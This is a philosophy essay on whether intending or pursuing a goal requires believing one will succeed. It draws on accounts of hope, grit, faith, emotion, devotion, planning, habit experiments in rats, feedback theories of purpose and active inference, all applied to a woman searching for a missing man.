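This answer gives the searcher little help, because finding the man isn't up to her. Morton and Paul (2019) argue in *Grit* that nearly every project that requires perseverance raises the same difficulty. A student starting a doctorate doesn't know whether hard work will be enough, and every unexpected setback is relevant to whether it will. She can keep asking that question without being insincere. If she has turned down a well-paid job and moved across the country to live on a small stipend, her commitment doesn't seem to lack anything.

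### A runner who only hopes

Rioux keeps the claim about evidence and rejects the claim about seriousness. Her example is Betsy, who has decided to run a marathon although her past attempts to become athletic have gone badly. Betsy thinks her chances are low, but she believes neither that she'll run it nor that she won't. She tries out different training plans, runs with a partner and hires an expensive coach, knowing that it may all be a waste. When people ask her why she does it, she says she hopes to run the marathon.

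If serious decisions require belief, Betsy hasn't seriously decided to run the marathon. Rioux finds this implausible, because it would be irrational of her to enter a cycle race on the same day or never to register for the marathon. Entering the cycle race wouldn't be irrational if she had only decided to take a few steps towards running and see how things turned out.

Betsy can also plan for failure. Marušić worries that someone who plans partly on succeeding and partly on failing could accept a series of bets that would lose her money whatever happened. Rioux answers that the plans for failure are only backups, like the golfer's spare ball. Betsy may save for next year's race as long as she can still afford the coach.

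According to Rioux, believing in success could even do harm. Someone who has given up coffee might need to make a long detour to avoid a café. If he already believes he'll keep his resolution, and he is in a hurry, the detour looks like a waste of time. This argument is less convincing, because he may believe he'll succeed partly because he expects to make such detours, in which case he can't stop making them and keep the belief.

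A harder case for Rioux is a smoker who falls asleep with a cigarette in his mouth and nearly sets fire to the house with his children inside. "I hope to quit" sounds feeble if he says it to his partner. Rioux replies that if the smoker promised to quit, he would invite his partner to rely on something he has no right to be confident about. Rioux thinks the smoker does better to say that he has decided to quit once and for all, that it will be very hard, and that he hopes to manage it.

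### What hope contains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "standard account" of hope, on which hoping for something is wanting it and believing that it is possible. Many versions add that the person must not be certain of it. Chignell reports that nearly all philosophers of hope now think this account is incomplete. In Adrienne Martin's example, two cancer patients in an early drug trial want equally strongly to be cured, and both know that the drug has less than a 1 per cent chance of curing them. The standard account implies that they hope equally, even though one dwells on how small the chance is and the thought of being one of the few it cures keeps the other going.

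Rioux and Chignell think the difference lies in attention. A hopeful person tends to keep thinking of the outcome as something that could happen, even when it is improbable. When Betsy thinks about the marathon this way, she begins to imagine how she could come to run it, and she notices methods she would have missed while brooding on her failures. Her estimate of her chances needn't rise. Rioux thinks this also explains why Marušić is right that someone who has made a decision should look at her future differently from an onlooker. Betsy has to find the means to run the marathon, so she has a reason for hope that the onlooker doesn't have.

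The doubtful searcher can hope, in this sense, to find the man even though her evidence doesn't support a belief that she will. That hope would explain why she keeps thinking of new places to put up posters. But it replaces only the belief that she *will* find him. It still includes a belief that she might, which is roughly what Adams and O'Shaughnessy require for an intention.

That belief needn't come with a credence. A woman with a credence gap can believe that finding him is possible without having any degree of confidence that she will. Chignell's version is looser still, because it requires only that a person presuppose that the outcome is possible. Someone who has never considered her chances might do this just by studying the faces at the railway station. The woman who believes that the man drowned can't hope to find him on any of these accounts. She can only wish that she could.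 (Rioux adds that it is irrational to hope for something that one knows won't happen, however useful the hope might be.)

### Grit and faith

Psychologists have found that "grit", the capacity to persevere with difficult long-term goals, correlates strongly with self-control, as Rioux notes in *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021). But Morton and Paul think that people often give up for a reason that has little to do with temptation. An academic who leaves the profession after a run of rejections, for example, does so because she has come to think that further work won't be enough for her to succeed.

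Suppose a student values finishing a doctorate at 100 and becoming a lawyer at 60, and gives herself a 90 per cent chance of becoming a lawyer if she switches. Switching has an expected value of 54. If she gives herself a 60 per cent chance of finishing the doctorate, staying has an expected value of 60, so she should stay. If a poor grade then lowers that chance to 50 per cent, the expected value of staying falls to 50 and she should leave, even though she values the doctorate as much as ever. Someone who switched whenever the alternative had a higher expected value would rarely finish anything difficult, because most difficult projects look unlikely to succeed at some point.

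Morton and Paul suggest that gritty people require more evidence than an onlooker would before revising their view of their chances. After a student gets a poor grade, her brother might lower his estimate of her chances to 50 per cent while she waits to see how the next term goes. Both can be rational, on this view, because evidence about a distant outcome is often inconclusive, and there may be several reasonable standards for how much is needed to draw a conclusion. The practical benefits of perseverance can help to select one of these standards, but they don't count as evidence or justify ignoring clear signs of failure. Morton and Paul add that people who face poverty or severe discrimination may do better to respond quickly to bad news.

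*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), a reply to Morton and Paul, objects that their account makes it hard to connect how a person deliberates before she commits herself with how she deliberates afterwards. If the student would have treated a poor grade in June as a good reason not to enrol, it seems odd that a similar grade should carry less weight in October because she has enrolled. Morton and Paul can answer that people need to be able to make commitments that survive setbacks, but this answer is practical and the objection seems to be about evidence.

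Whether or not the account works, grit of this kind keeps a person's opinion about success steady but doesn't remove it. Morton and Paul allow that her expectations may be quite low. To commit herself to a goal, she must at least believe that reaching it is possible.

Some philosophers of religion have separated commitment from belief more sharply. In "Propositional Faith" (2013), Daniel Howard-Snyder argues that a person can have faith that something is so while being in doubt about it. She must take some positive stance on whether it is true, but assuming it is enough. In an example he borrows from William Alston, a defensive captain in American football assumes that the other side will make a certain play and positions his team to meet it, without believing that they will. The doubtful searcher could likewise have faith that she'll find the man if she plans her Saturdays on the assumption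 that he is somewhere in the city. Howard-Snyder doesn't extend this to people who disbelieve the claim, so a woman who believes that the man is dead can't have faith that she'll find him.

Daniel McKaughan places more weight on action. He holds that a person can have faith by committing herself to someone or something and acting accordingly, and that hope can sustain the commitment when she lacks belief. Faith of this kind must still meet whatever condition hope has. Lara Buchak describes faith as a commitment to act on a claim without looking for counterevidence, and without reconsidering if some turns up. As Morton and Paul summarize her view, faith is justified only if the person has a high credence in the claim, the counterevidence isn't conclusive, and making the commitment has a higher expected utility than her other options, given her attitude to risk. A searcher with a credence of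 0.1 might have this kind of faith, but it wouldn't be justified by Buchak's standard. Morton and Paul also think that refusing to look at evidence is a bad policy for anyone who still has to improve. A novelist who never shows anyone her work won't find out what is wrong with it, and a searcher who avoids news of the man will search less well.

### Acting out of emotion

The woman who believes that the man drowned can't rely on hope, but she might be acting out of grief. Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) collects seemingly purposeless things that people do in the grip of an emotion. Jane, who hates Joan, gouges the eyes out of a photograph of Joan. A widower rolls around in his wife's clothes. Someone kicks a door in anger. Hursthouse holds that people do such things intentionally but not for a reason, and that they wouldn't do them if they weren't in the grip of the emotion.

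Philosophers commonly explain an action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, a man presses a switch because he wants light and believes that pressing it will give him some. When Jane damages a photograph of Joan, whom she hates, this kind of explanation seems to require that Jane believe something absurd, such as that damaging the photograph will hurt Joan. Hursthouse says that Jane just wanted to do it, and that her hatred is explanation enough.

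*Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen 2015) reports Michael Smith's reply that the widower wants to roll around in the clothes and has the ordinary belief that he can do so by doing just what he is doing. Grief explains why he wants to. If Smith is right, the widower's end is the action itself, and he can hardly doubt that he'll achieve it. Sabine Döring instead thinks that grief can fail to provide any end, because nothing the widower does could undo his loss, and that the feeling moves him by itself. On both views, he isn't acting for the sake of a further outcome that he doesn't expect.

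Peter Goldie's account does include a further outcome, but only an imagined one. Jane wants to scratch out Joan's own eyes but is restrained by the norms of civilized behavior, so she imagines doing it and attacks the picture instead. Although she wants to blind Joan, she is not pursuing that goal.

Scarantino and Nielsen reject explanations like Smith's. They imagine a second widower who rolls around in his wife's clothes because he has a fetish for them. He has the same desire and belief as the first but isn't acting out of grief, so this desire and belief can't be what makes the first widower's action emotional. They also discuss a father, enraged at a dog that attacked his daughter, who keeps shooting it long after it is clearly dead. If he were shooting only to kill the dog, he would have stopped. These cases are good reasons to think that a belief and a desire don't explain everything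 about emotional action, but weaker reasons to think that the belief is missing. The grieving widower would presumably put the clothes down if he learned that they were a neighbour's.

In Scarantino and Nielsen's own theory, an emotion is a tendency to pursue a certain kind of goal ahead of whatever else the person is doing. The goal of fear is to avoid a danger, and the goal of love is to be close to someone. People don't choose these goals by considering their beliefs and desires, so it seems they could have one without any opinion about its success. However, the theory also includes a stage at which the person monitors whether the goal is achievable and fits her values. If the goal fails either test, she may do something else instead. The widower, for example, can't be close to his wife, so he gets close to her clothes. Scarantino and Nielsen compare this to a male stickleback that starts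 digging when it meets a rival at the border of their territories and is moved both to attack and to flee.

The same explanation might fit the woman who thinks the man drowned. She can't be with him, so she spends her Saturdays in the streets where he was last seen. If that is all she is doing, she isn't pursuing the goal of finding him, however carefully she looks at the people who pass. On this theory, people who judge a goal to be out of reach tend to pursue a different goal instead, which is closer to what a defender of a belief condition would expect.

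Emotion might also make her behave in ways that conflict with what she believes. Scarantino and Nielsen mention people with a phobia who believe a picture of a snake is harmless but still move quickly away from it. Tamar Gendler calls automatic responses of this kind aliefs. Longing might similarly make the searcher's heart jump whenever she sees a man of the right height, although she believes the man she is looking for is dead. But two years of Saturday searches take a good deal of organising, which makes them very different from an automatic response.

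### Caring and devotion

Devotion may better explain a search that lasts for years. In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), Harry Frankfurt argues that a person who cares about something identifies with it, so she counts harm to it as her own loss and benefit to it as her own gain. Caring also guides her actions over a long time, unlike a passing want. Sometimes she cares so much that she can't bring herself to act otherwise. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity and illustrates it with Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other.

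Frankfurt's account of caring doesn't refer to the chances of success. If the searcher finds it unthinkable to stay at home on a Saturday, she hasn't reached that position by estimating how likely she is to find the man. But caring about him doesn't settle what she should do, since she could express the same care by lighting candles or looking after his mother. Her caring explains why she shows his photograph to strangers only if she also thinks of this as a way of finding him. On Frankfurt's account, then, she doesn't need any belief in success, but she still needs a means belief.

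In *Philosophy of Devotion*, Paul Katsafanas uses "devotion" more specifically to mean holding some values in a way that argument can't disturb. A devoted person can discuss these values, and even admit that she has no answer to an objection, without treating this as a reason to give them up. Suppose the searcher is devoted to the principle that one doesn't abandon a missing friend. A detective might convince her that the man is dead, and she might still go out to search on Saturday, because nothing the detective says bears on the principle.

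Devotion differs from grit as Morton and Paul describe it. A gritty searcher is slow to lower her estimate of her chances, but she stops if it falls far enough. A devoted searcher can revise her estimate as fast as the evidence requires, because she doesn't consult it in deciding whether to search. Of the attitudes that might keep someone searching, devotion seems to depend least on what she thinks about success, and it also invites the most suspicion about what she is trying to achieve.

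### Acting without regard to the result

Two ancient texts recommend something like this attitude. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, the warrior Arjuna loses heart before a battle against his own relatives and teachers. Krishna tells him that he has a claim to his actions but never to their fruits, and that he should be the same in success and failure. Arjuna should still act for an end, because Krishna also says that a wise person acts to hold the world together. Later, Krishna tells him that the enemy's warriors are as good as dead and that he will win. Arjuna therefore has every reason to believe in his success, but Krishna asks him not to care about it for his own sake.

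In Cicero's *On Ends*, Cato explains Stoic ethics by comparing a good person to an archer. The archer's ultimate end is to do everything he can to shoot straight, and hitting the target is only something he selects to aim at. If a gust of wind carries the arrow away, he has still achieved that end. The comparison separates what someone aims at from what she counts as success. A devoted searcher seems to make the same distinction when she comes home content after a day of finding nothing.

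Plutarch, a critic of the Stoics, objected that it is absurd to say that an archer does everything in his power not in order to hit the mark but in order to do everything in his power. He has a point, because nobody could work out what counts as shooting well without mentioning the target. The archer chooses his stance and the angle of his bow by asking what would put the arrow there. So hitting the target is still one of his ends, even if it isn't his ultimate one. He also seems to need to believe that a good shot could hit it. If the target were a mile out of range, it is unclear what would count as doing everything he could.

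In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant says that morality commands us to promote the highest good, a world in which people are virtuous and are happy in proportion to their virtue. Most people would think this end hopeless. Kant argues that if it were impossible, the moral law would be directing us to an imaginary end, and the law itself would be flawed. So we must assume that the highest good is possible. Since happiness doesn't naturally match virtue, he thinks we must also assume that God exists. He doesn't claim that anyone can know these things, only that we are entitled to assume them because we need them in order to act as we should.

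Kant considers an apparent counterexample in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). A righteous man, like Spinoza, is convinced that there is no God and no life after death. He sees that honest people suffer from poverty, disease and early death just as other animals do. Kant says this man would have to give up the goal as impossible unless he assumes that there is a God.

A critic could reply that someone can promote a goal without completing it. The righteous man can make one deserving neighbour a little happier, and so bring the world slightly closer to the highest good, without believing that anyone will ever reach it. He only needs to believe that progress is possible. This reply is harder to apply to the searcher, because she can't partly find a man, although she can cross streets off a list.

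Kant himself asks for less in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where the end is permanent peace between states. He says that we have a duty to act in line with this end even if there isn't the slightest likelihood of achieving it, as long as nobody can demonstrate that it is impossible. The woman who has no view of her chances meets this negative condition. Perhaps even the woman who is sure that the man drowned meets it, if nobody has found a body, because it concerns what can be proved and not what she believes.

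### Finding him or keeping faith with him

A critic can use Kant's main claim to challenge the example of devotion. If the woman who thinks the man drowned had finding him as her end, she would have to assume that she could find him. She does not assume this, so her end must be something else, such as keeping faith with him by looking, which she achieves every week. Her search then does not support the idea that people can pursue an end without thinking it possible, because she has no doubt about reaching her actual end.

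This objection is very plausible for some devoted people. But the critic can't infer that her end has changed just from the fact that she doesn't think she can find him, because whether someone can have an end she thinks impossible is the question at issue. The critic needs independent evidence of what her end is, and the best place to look is situations where the two ends would lead her to behave differently.

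| Situation | Her end is finding him | Her end is keeping faith by looking |
|---|---|---|
| Trained searchers offer to cover the same streets, and would do better without her | She stays at home | She goes out anyway, or feels that she has deserted him |
| She searches carefully all day and learns nothing | She is disappointed | She has done what she set out to do |
| The police find him by accident | She has what she was looking for | She is delighted, but her search was already a success |
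| Somebody identifies his body | She stops | She may go on walking the same streets, as people go on visiting a grave |

None of these signs is decisive. A woman might refuse the trained searchers because she wants to be the one who finds him, and she would still be wanting an outcome. Someone whose goal is to find him might keep up the walks after his body is identified because they have become a habit, or because she has made friends along the way. The signs are more convincing together. If she hands over her maps to the searchers, waits by the telephone, and is miserable when they say they have found nothing, it would be unreasonable to say she only wanted to go for walks.

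The two ends can also depend on each other. Her search keeps faith with the man only if she really looks, which means doing what would be likely to find him if he were there. Frankfurt observes in "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992) that people need something to work towards, because otherwise nothing they did would seem worth doing, so part of the value of an end lies in the activity it makes possible. The searcher may have come to need her Saturdays in this way. The critic is right that she gets something out of every Saturday, but it doesn't follow that she has stopped trying to find him, since that aim still determines which streets she walks and what she asks people.

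These tests work best for the doubter, who gives herself a 10 per cent chance and would give the trained searchers perhaps 20. If she wants to find him, she has a clear reason to stay at home. The woman who is certain that nobody could find him has no such reason, because she thinks she loses nothing by going out herself, whatever her aim. Her lack of disappointment in the evening may show only that she expected nothing. She would run to him if she saw him, as the executioner test requires, but so would neighbours who have never looked for him.

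It would be more revealing if she took trouble over things that matter only to finding him. Suppose that after five years she pays an artist to alter the photograph to show how he would look now. This adds little to the walk as an act of loyalty, but it would help a great deal in finding him if he were alive. It is good evidence that finding him is still her goal, and some evidence that she is less certain he drowned than she says.

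## Pursuit by disposition through habits, settled plans and feedback

Suppose that in the first week the doubtful searcher gave herself a 70 per cent chance of finding the man, and planned her Saturdays around the search. Three years later she would say 10 per cent if asked, but she still goes out with her posters every Saturday morning. She may still be looking for him, or she may only be carrying on out of habit.

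### Plans that outlast the confidence behind them

Bratman's theory of planning explains how she could still be looking. In 1987 he called people's tendency to keep an intention without reconsidering it "stability or inertia", and in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* he counts it as part of what an intention is. The tendency is useful because deliberation takes time and other plans come to depend on what a person has decided. Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which has no authority once the facts turn out differently. Bratman thinks this comparison makes it easy to overlook the pressures towards stability.

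On his view, people needn't respond to every change of belief in the same way. Someone who comes to believe that she can't do what she intends must reconsider, because he requires intentions to be consistent with beliefs. If she discovers another reason in favour of her plan, she needn't give it any thought. Other changes give her some reason to reconsider without obliging her to. For example, someone on the way to the theatre might find that the tickets cost more than expected, or hear about a string quartet playing the same evening. The searcher's loss of confidence seems to belong with these cases, because it weakens her reasons for going but she still believes she can find the man.

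Whether she should reconsider her plan depends on whether she would gain more by changing it than she would lose by thinking about it. Suppose that a Saturday spent searching is now worth 10 to her and a Saturday with her sister is worth 12. If she reconsidered, she would switch and gain 2, but she would lose 3 by spending a painful evening on the question and untangling everything she has arranged around the search. So she does better to go out searching, although she would choose her sister's if she were starting from scratch. But if the same comparison holds for the next 50 Saturdays, giving up the search gains her 100 for about the same loss. Inertia is therefore a poor reason to keep searching for another year, even though it can justify going out this week.

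People seldom work this out, and rely instead on habits of noticing what deserves a second thought. According to Bratman, it is reasonable for the searcher not to reconsider her plan if the habits that keep her from doing so serve her rational desires well enough in the long run. If it was reasonable to form the plan, and has been reasonable since then not to reconsider it, it is reasonable to carry it out today. He restricts this to cases in which she hasn't deliberated about whether to reconsider, to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is following a generally useful rule when breaking it would clearly be better. A searcher who has thought the matter through and concluded that she should stop can't justify going out to search by arguing that quick changes of mind are usually a mistake.

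Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, distinguishes inertia from reasonable stability, which Bratman conflated in his early work. Inertia is a passive tendency to go on unless something intervenes, while reasonable stability also includes a readiness to reconsider when something important changes. If the searcher heard that the man had used his bank card in Lisbon but still put up her posters at the same railway station that Saturday, her plan would have little more than inertia. If she booked a flight to Lisbon instead, her plan would still be guiding her towards him.

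A plan can begin with belief in success and continue without it. A cognitivist has to say that her intention ended the day she stopped believing she would find him, even though she went on ordering posters and turning down other invitations. The woman who comes to believe the man drowned is obliged to reconsider, but until she does, she may still irrationally intend to find him.

### Pressing a lever for food one no longer likes

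Perhaps the Saturday walks no longer depend on any plan. Psychologists who study animals have ways of telling goal-directed actions from habits. On Anthony Dickinson's definition, which *Instrumental Actions* quotes from a 2016 paper, an action is goal-directed if it depends on two representations working together, one of the causal relation between the action and its outcome and one of the outcome's current value. With a habit, a situation triggers an action because the action has brought rewards in that situation before, regardless of what the animal now wants or what the action would now achieve.

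A rat that presses a lever out of habit looks the same as one that presses it to get food. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) told the two apart by making the food unattractive, a method called outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

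Leaving the food out of the test was essential because, if pressing had still produced it, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without the food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. The control group shows that they weren't pressing less just because an aversion puts rats off pressing in general. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

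Some pressing continued even so, and Dickinson and his colleagues suspected that it was habitual. Adams followed this up in a study published the next year, in which some rats made 100 rewarded presses before the food was devalued and others made 500. After the devaluation, the rats that had made 100 presses pressed less, while those that had made 500 pressed as much as if the food had kept its value.

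Dickinson argued in 1985 that steady pressing, rather than the amount of practice itself, makes a rat lose track of the connection between pressing and food. A well-practised rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences what happens to its food supply when it presses less. He and his colleagues later tested this idea on preschool children, who performed actions to watch video clips. Children who had practised with two actions to choose between later avoided the one that led to a clip they had grown tired of. Children who had practised one action at a time chose both equally, although the two groups had performed each action equally often.

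The other standard test, contingency degradation, changes the connection between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment, in which an animal learns to press a lever for a pellet. The experimenter then starts delivering pellets whether or not the animal presses, and it presses less. In the inequality that described the doubtful searcher, (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *C*, devaluation lowers *V* and contingency degradation lowers *p*₁ − *p*₀. If a press brings a pellet one time in ten, and pellets start to arrive one time in ten without a press, the difference falls from 0.1 to 0. A goal-directed action should become less frequent in both tests, whereas a pure habit shouldn't change in either.

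The evidence about people is much less consistent. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training made adults less sensitive to devaluation, as it had made rats. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to induce habits experimentally, and two other groups also failed to replicate the 2009 finding. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reported that longer training on a mobile app game did produce habits. The most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, although they had practised more and won more. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) reported that the other test did not detect habits induced in people.

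The results in rats are also mixed. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 training sessions and insensitive after 31, which fits the usual account, but that they were also insensitive after only two or eight. Rats with 31 sessions could reliably tell the lever they had trained on from an unfamiliar one, while the least-trained rats apparently could not. Insensitivity to the outcome's value may therefore show either that an animal has a settled habit or that it has hardly learned what the lever does. If the searcher failed a test of this kind, an onlooker could not be sure that habit was the reason.

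Dickinson's definition doesn't mention expecting to succeed. A rat may have to press many times for each pellet, so any one press will probably bring nothing, but the rat can still be pressing because pressing produces food. The definition does require something like a means belief. *Instrumental Actions* suggests that the representation of the causal relation could be a belief about which action will bring about the outcome, and compares it with a subjective probability. That would be the probability of the outcome *given* the action, which can be low.

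In one respect, though, the definition seems to require more than a bare means belief. The woman who thinks the man drowned can have that belief, but she doesn't think her photographs will affect whether she finds him. For her, *p*₁ − *p*₀ is 0, as it should be for the rat whose pellets come regardless of what it does. Dickinson says the two representations must make the action a rational way to reach the goal, and they can't easily do that if she believes the action won't affect the outcome.

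Both tests can be applied to the doubtful searcher. The offer from trained searchers was close to a contingency test, because it meant the man might be found even if she stayed home. For a devaluation test, suppose she learns that he left town after stealing her mother's savings, and she no longer wants to find him. If she still walks to the railway station with her posters the next Saturday, before she notices what she is doing, she is acting out of habit.

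A habitual action might still have a goal. *Instrumental Actions* argues that habits are directed at outcomes too. A situation comes to trigger an action because the action has often brought a reward, and habits exist so that animals can keep getting such rewards. On this view, a rat that presses a lever from habit is pressing to get food, even if it no longer likes the food.

This argument gives an awkward result for the searcher. She has never found the man, so finding him can't have strengthened her habit. The relief of doing something may have strengthened it, or a cup of tea with the other volunteers, and by this argument those are the ends her habit serves. She could have the right end only if her walks belonged to a broader habit, such as looking for what she has lost, which has often led her to find keys and umbrellas.

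### Trembling on a safe bridge

Another possibility is that an alief, in Gendler's sense, directs her. An alief combines a representation of something, a feeling, and a readiness to move, and it responds to appearances and habit instead of evidence. One of Gendler's examples is a man who is completely convinced that the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon is safe but trembles and can't bring himself to walk out on it. In an experiment by Paul Rozin, people watched sugar going into two bottles, labelled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide", and were then reluctant to eat from the second. People were also reluctant, though less so, to eat from a bottle labelled as *not* containing cyanide.

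Glüer and Wikforss (2013) raise a dilemma in *Aiming at Truth* for explaining actions by aliefs. They argue that a state can explain an intentional action through its content only if it represents the world as being a certain way. A state that merely represents a cliff, which might be anywhere or nowhere, is like a torn piece of paper found in a drawer with the word "cliff" on it, and wouldn't make anyone step back. But if the man's alief represents the drop in front of him as a real danger, it looks very like an irrational belief, even if it resists evidence, since paranoid beliefs do too. If the alief doesn't represent anything as true, it may cause him to tremble, but he doesn't tremble intentionally.

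Gendler thinks there is room for a kind of explanation between reflex and belief. The lever experiments give her some support, since a habitual press is more than a twitch but doesn't depend on what the rat believes about the food. Even Glüer and Wikforss allow that some of her cases may not be describable as irrational belief. But aliefs respond to what seems to be present, and finding the man has yet to happen, which is a further reason to doubt that an alief could direct a long search.

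### Purpose in a thermostat, a heart and a ball

A different approach starts with systems that have no beliefs. In 1943, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed explaining purpose by feedback. In the cases that interested them most, the difference between a system's present state and a final state controls what the system does. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, corrects its course using signals from its target. They contrasted this with a snake's strike at a frog, which the snake can't correct once it has begun.

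Feedback requires no estimate of success. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 21 degrees in winter and leaves the front door open. The room stays at 15 degrees, and the thermostat keeps the boiler on because 15 is less than 21. No part of it detects that the room will never reach 21. The feedback account explains this behaviour without beliefs, though Dennett would be willing to credit even a thermostat with them.

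The searcher's case shows a weakness in the original proposal. As Richard Taylor and Israel Scheffler objected, animals and people can pursue things that aren't there, as when a cat waits by a hole with no mouse in it. No signals come from a missing mouse, and if the man drowned, none have come from him in three years. One natural repair is to have the system compare the present state with an internal standard. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting, and the searcher compares the faces she sees with her memory of his. This requires her to represent what she is looking for, but not to have any view about whether she will find it.

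Ernest Nagel looked for purpose in the pattern of a system's behaviour. One mark of a goal-directed system is plasticity, the ability to reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. Another is persistence, the ability to compensate when pushed off course. But a ball in a bowl has both, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back if nudged.

Nagel therefore added that the factors involved must be able to vary independently. The boiler could in principle be on or off at any room temperature, and the thermostat's wiring makes one depend on the other. This requirement excludes the ball, because the ball's position in the bowl fixes the force pulling it back, but Nagel seems to have added the requirement just for that purpose.

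Larry Wright's account rules out the ball more directly. He holds that a system does something for the sake of an end if doing it tends to bring about the end and the system does it *because* it tends to bring about the end. The ball rolls because of gravity and the slope, not because rolling leads to the bottom.

| Account | Thermostat | Heart | Ball in a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Yes: the difference from its setting controls the boiler | Only as part of a larger system that regulates blood pressure | No: nothing compares its position with a target |
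| Plasticity and persistence | Yes | As part of the same larger system | Yes, unless we also require independent factors |
| Wright | Yes: it switches the boiler on because that tends to warm the room | Yes, though this is better described as a function than a goal | No |

For the heart, Wright's "because" refers to natural selection. Animals now have beating hearts because animals whose hearts pumped blood survived. For the thermostat, it refers to a designer who chose the wiring. These histories explain a good deal, but relying on them can also lead us to find purposes where there are none. In a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, a laboratory hose leaks gas that knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak continues because it knocks him out, but knocking him out isn't its purpose.

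In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill discusses similar accounts of human action. In one example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up, and she likes lilies. Some philosophers say her liking them is a reason for his action because he acts on the belief that she does. Ruth Millikan's view, as Butterfill simplifies it, explains the purchase by past successes instead. Buying lilies has cheered people up before, partly because they liked lilies. Butterfill thinks each approach is right about a different kind of action. Some actions occur because they are in fact reasonable, such as running for a bus without knowing whether one hopes to reach it in time or to make the driver wait. Others occur partly because the agent is aware of her reasons.

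Millikan's approach handles the searcher's case better than the argument about habits did, because the successes needn't be her own. Showing photographs has led other people to the missing, and she may do it because it worked for them. She could then be acting for a good reason without any opinion about her chances. But both explanations of the lilies assume that Ashwin intends to cheer Sarah up. They explain what makes something his reason for acting, given that purpose, but they don't show that someone could have the purpose without any beliefs about it.

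The thermostat shows that a system can steer towards a state without representing its chances of reaching it. A defender of a belief condition can accept this. A goal, in the sense that matters for the searcher, is something for the sake of which someone acts, and the defender can say that being someone takes more than steering. The defender then needs to explain why the extra requirement should be a belief about success, when steering works without one.

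### A goal as a prediction

Active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, seems to make belief in success part of pursuing any goal. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses. When a prediction doesn't match the signals, the brain can revise the prediction, or the body can act to make it come true. To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and the muscles move until those sensations arrive. On this theory, the brain therefore encodes a goal as a prediction that one will reach it. If that prediction is a belief, everyone who pursues a goal believes that she will succeed.

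But the prediction is more like an intention than a belief, because it persists until the world matches it. Someone who believed that her arm was in the air would normally give up that belief when she felt the arm by her side. The prediction has to persist despite that evidence, or the arm would never move. According to the theory, this is why the brain gives less weight to the contrary signals.

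The mathematics makes the difference clearer. In a common version of the theory, an agent choosing between plans has two probability distributions over outcomes. *Q* gives the outcomes it expects if it follows a particular plan. *P* gives its "prior preferences", in which the outcomes it is seeking have high probabilities. The agent favours the plan that brings *Q* closest to *P*, and it measures the distance between them by

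*D* = the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of *Q*(*o*) × ln(*Q*(*o*) / *P*(*o*)).

(The full calculation includes another term, which penalises plans that would leave the agent with ambiguous evidence. It makes no difference here if the searcher will always know whether she has found the man.)

Suppose that her preferences give finding him a probability of 0.9 and not finding him 0.1. If she searches, she expects to find him with a probability of 0.1, so

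*D* = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76.

If she stays at home, she is certain not to find him, and *D* = ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. Searching brings her closer to what she prefers, so she goes. In this calculation, her "prediction" of finding him is 0.9 but her estimate of her chances is 0.1, and we would ordinarily call only the estimate her credence. Friston uses "belief" for any probability distribution of this kind, including ones that nobody would consciously accept or assert.

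So active inference doesn't show that people must believe they will reach their goals. If anything, it gives a larger role to beliefs about means, because the agent needs an estimate of what each plan would lead to. If the searcher thought she had no chance either way, *D* would be 2.30 for both plans, and the model would give her no reason to leave the house.

### An intention as a set of dispositions

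In *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, Núñez (2019) treats an intention as a cluster of dispositions that combines feedback and planning. Someone who intends an end keeps it as a settled goal, compares the current situation with it, and adjusts what she does accordingly. She rules out ends she thinks would conflict with it, works out the means she believes appropriate, and takes them if she can.

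Núñez's main example is his intention that he and his friends get together for beers on Friday. He can't control whether they come, because they may have better things to do. But he can send emails, keep track of who has replied, and avoid reminding one friend about a debt in case the reminder keeps him away. Núñez argues that if a state does everything that makes intentions important in explaining action, it is an intention. He can be in such a state about Friday, so he can intend that they meet. Similarly, the searcher depends on strangers who may not bother to look at a photograph, but this needn't prevent her from intending to find the man.

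Some philosophers say that people can intend only their own actions. On this view, Núñez intends only to do what he can to bring his friends together. Núñez replies with the example of a general who has ordered his troops to march south tomorrow and is certain that they will obey. By the afternoon, the general thinks there is nothing more for him to do and doesn't intend to do anything more, but he still intends that the troops march. He will say so if his lieutenant asks, and it would be irrational for him to decide to cut off the provisions they need for the journey.

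Núñez also discusses Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and doesn't touch the controls, but he is watching the road and would brake or steer if the car began to go wrong. He is therefore still guiding it. The searcher in her third year can be understood the same way. She may go for months without making a fresh decision, and an onlooker who saw only the same walk every Saturday might think she had stopped pursuing anything. Whether she is still pursuing her goal depends largely on what she would do if something changed.

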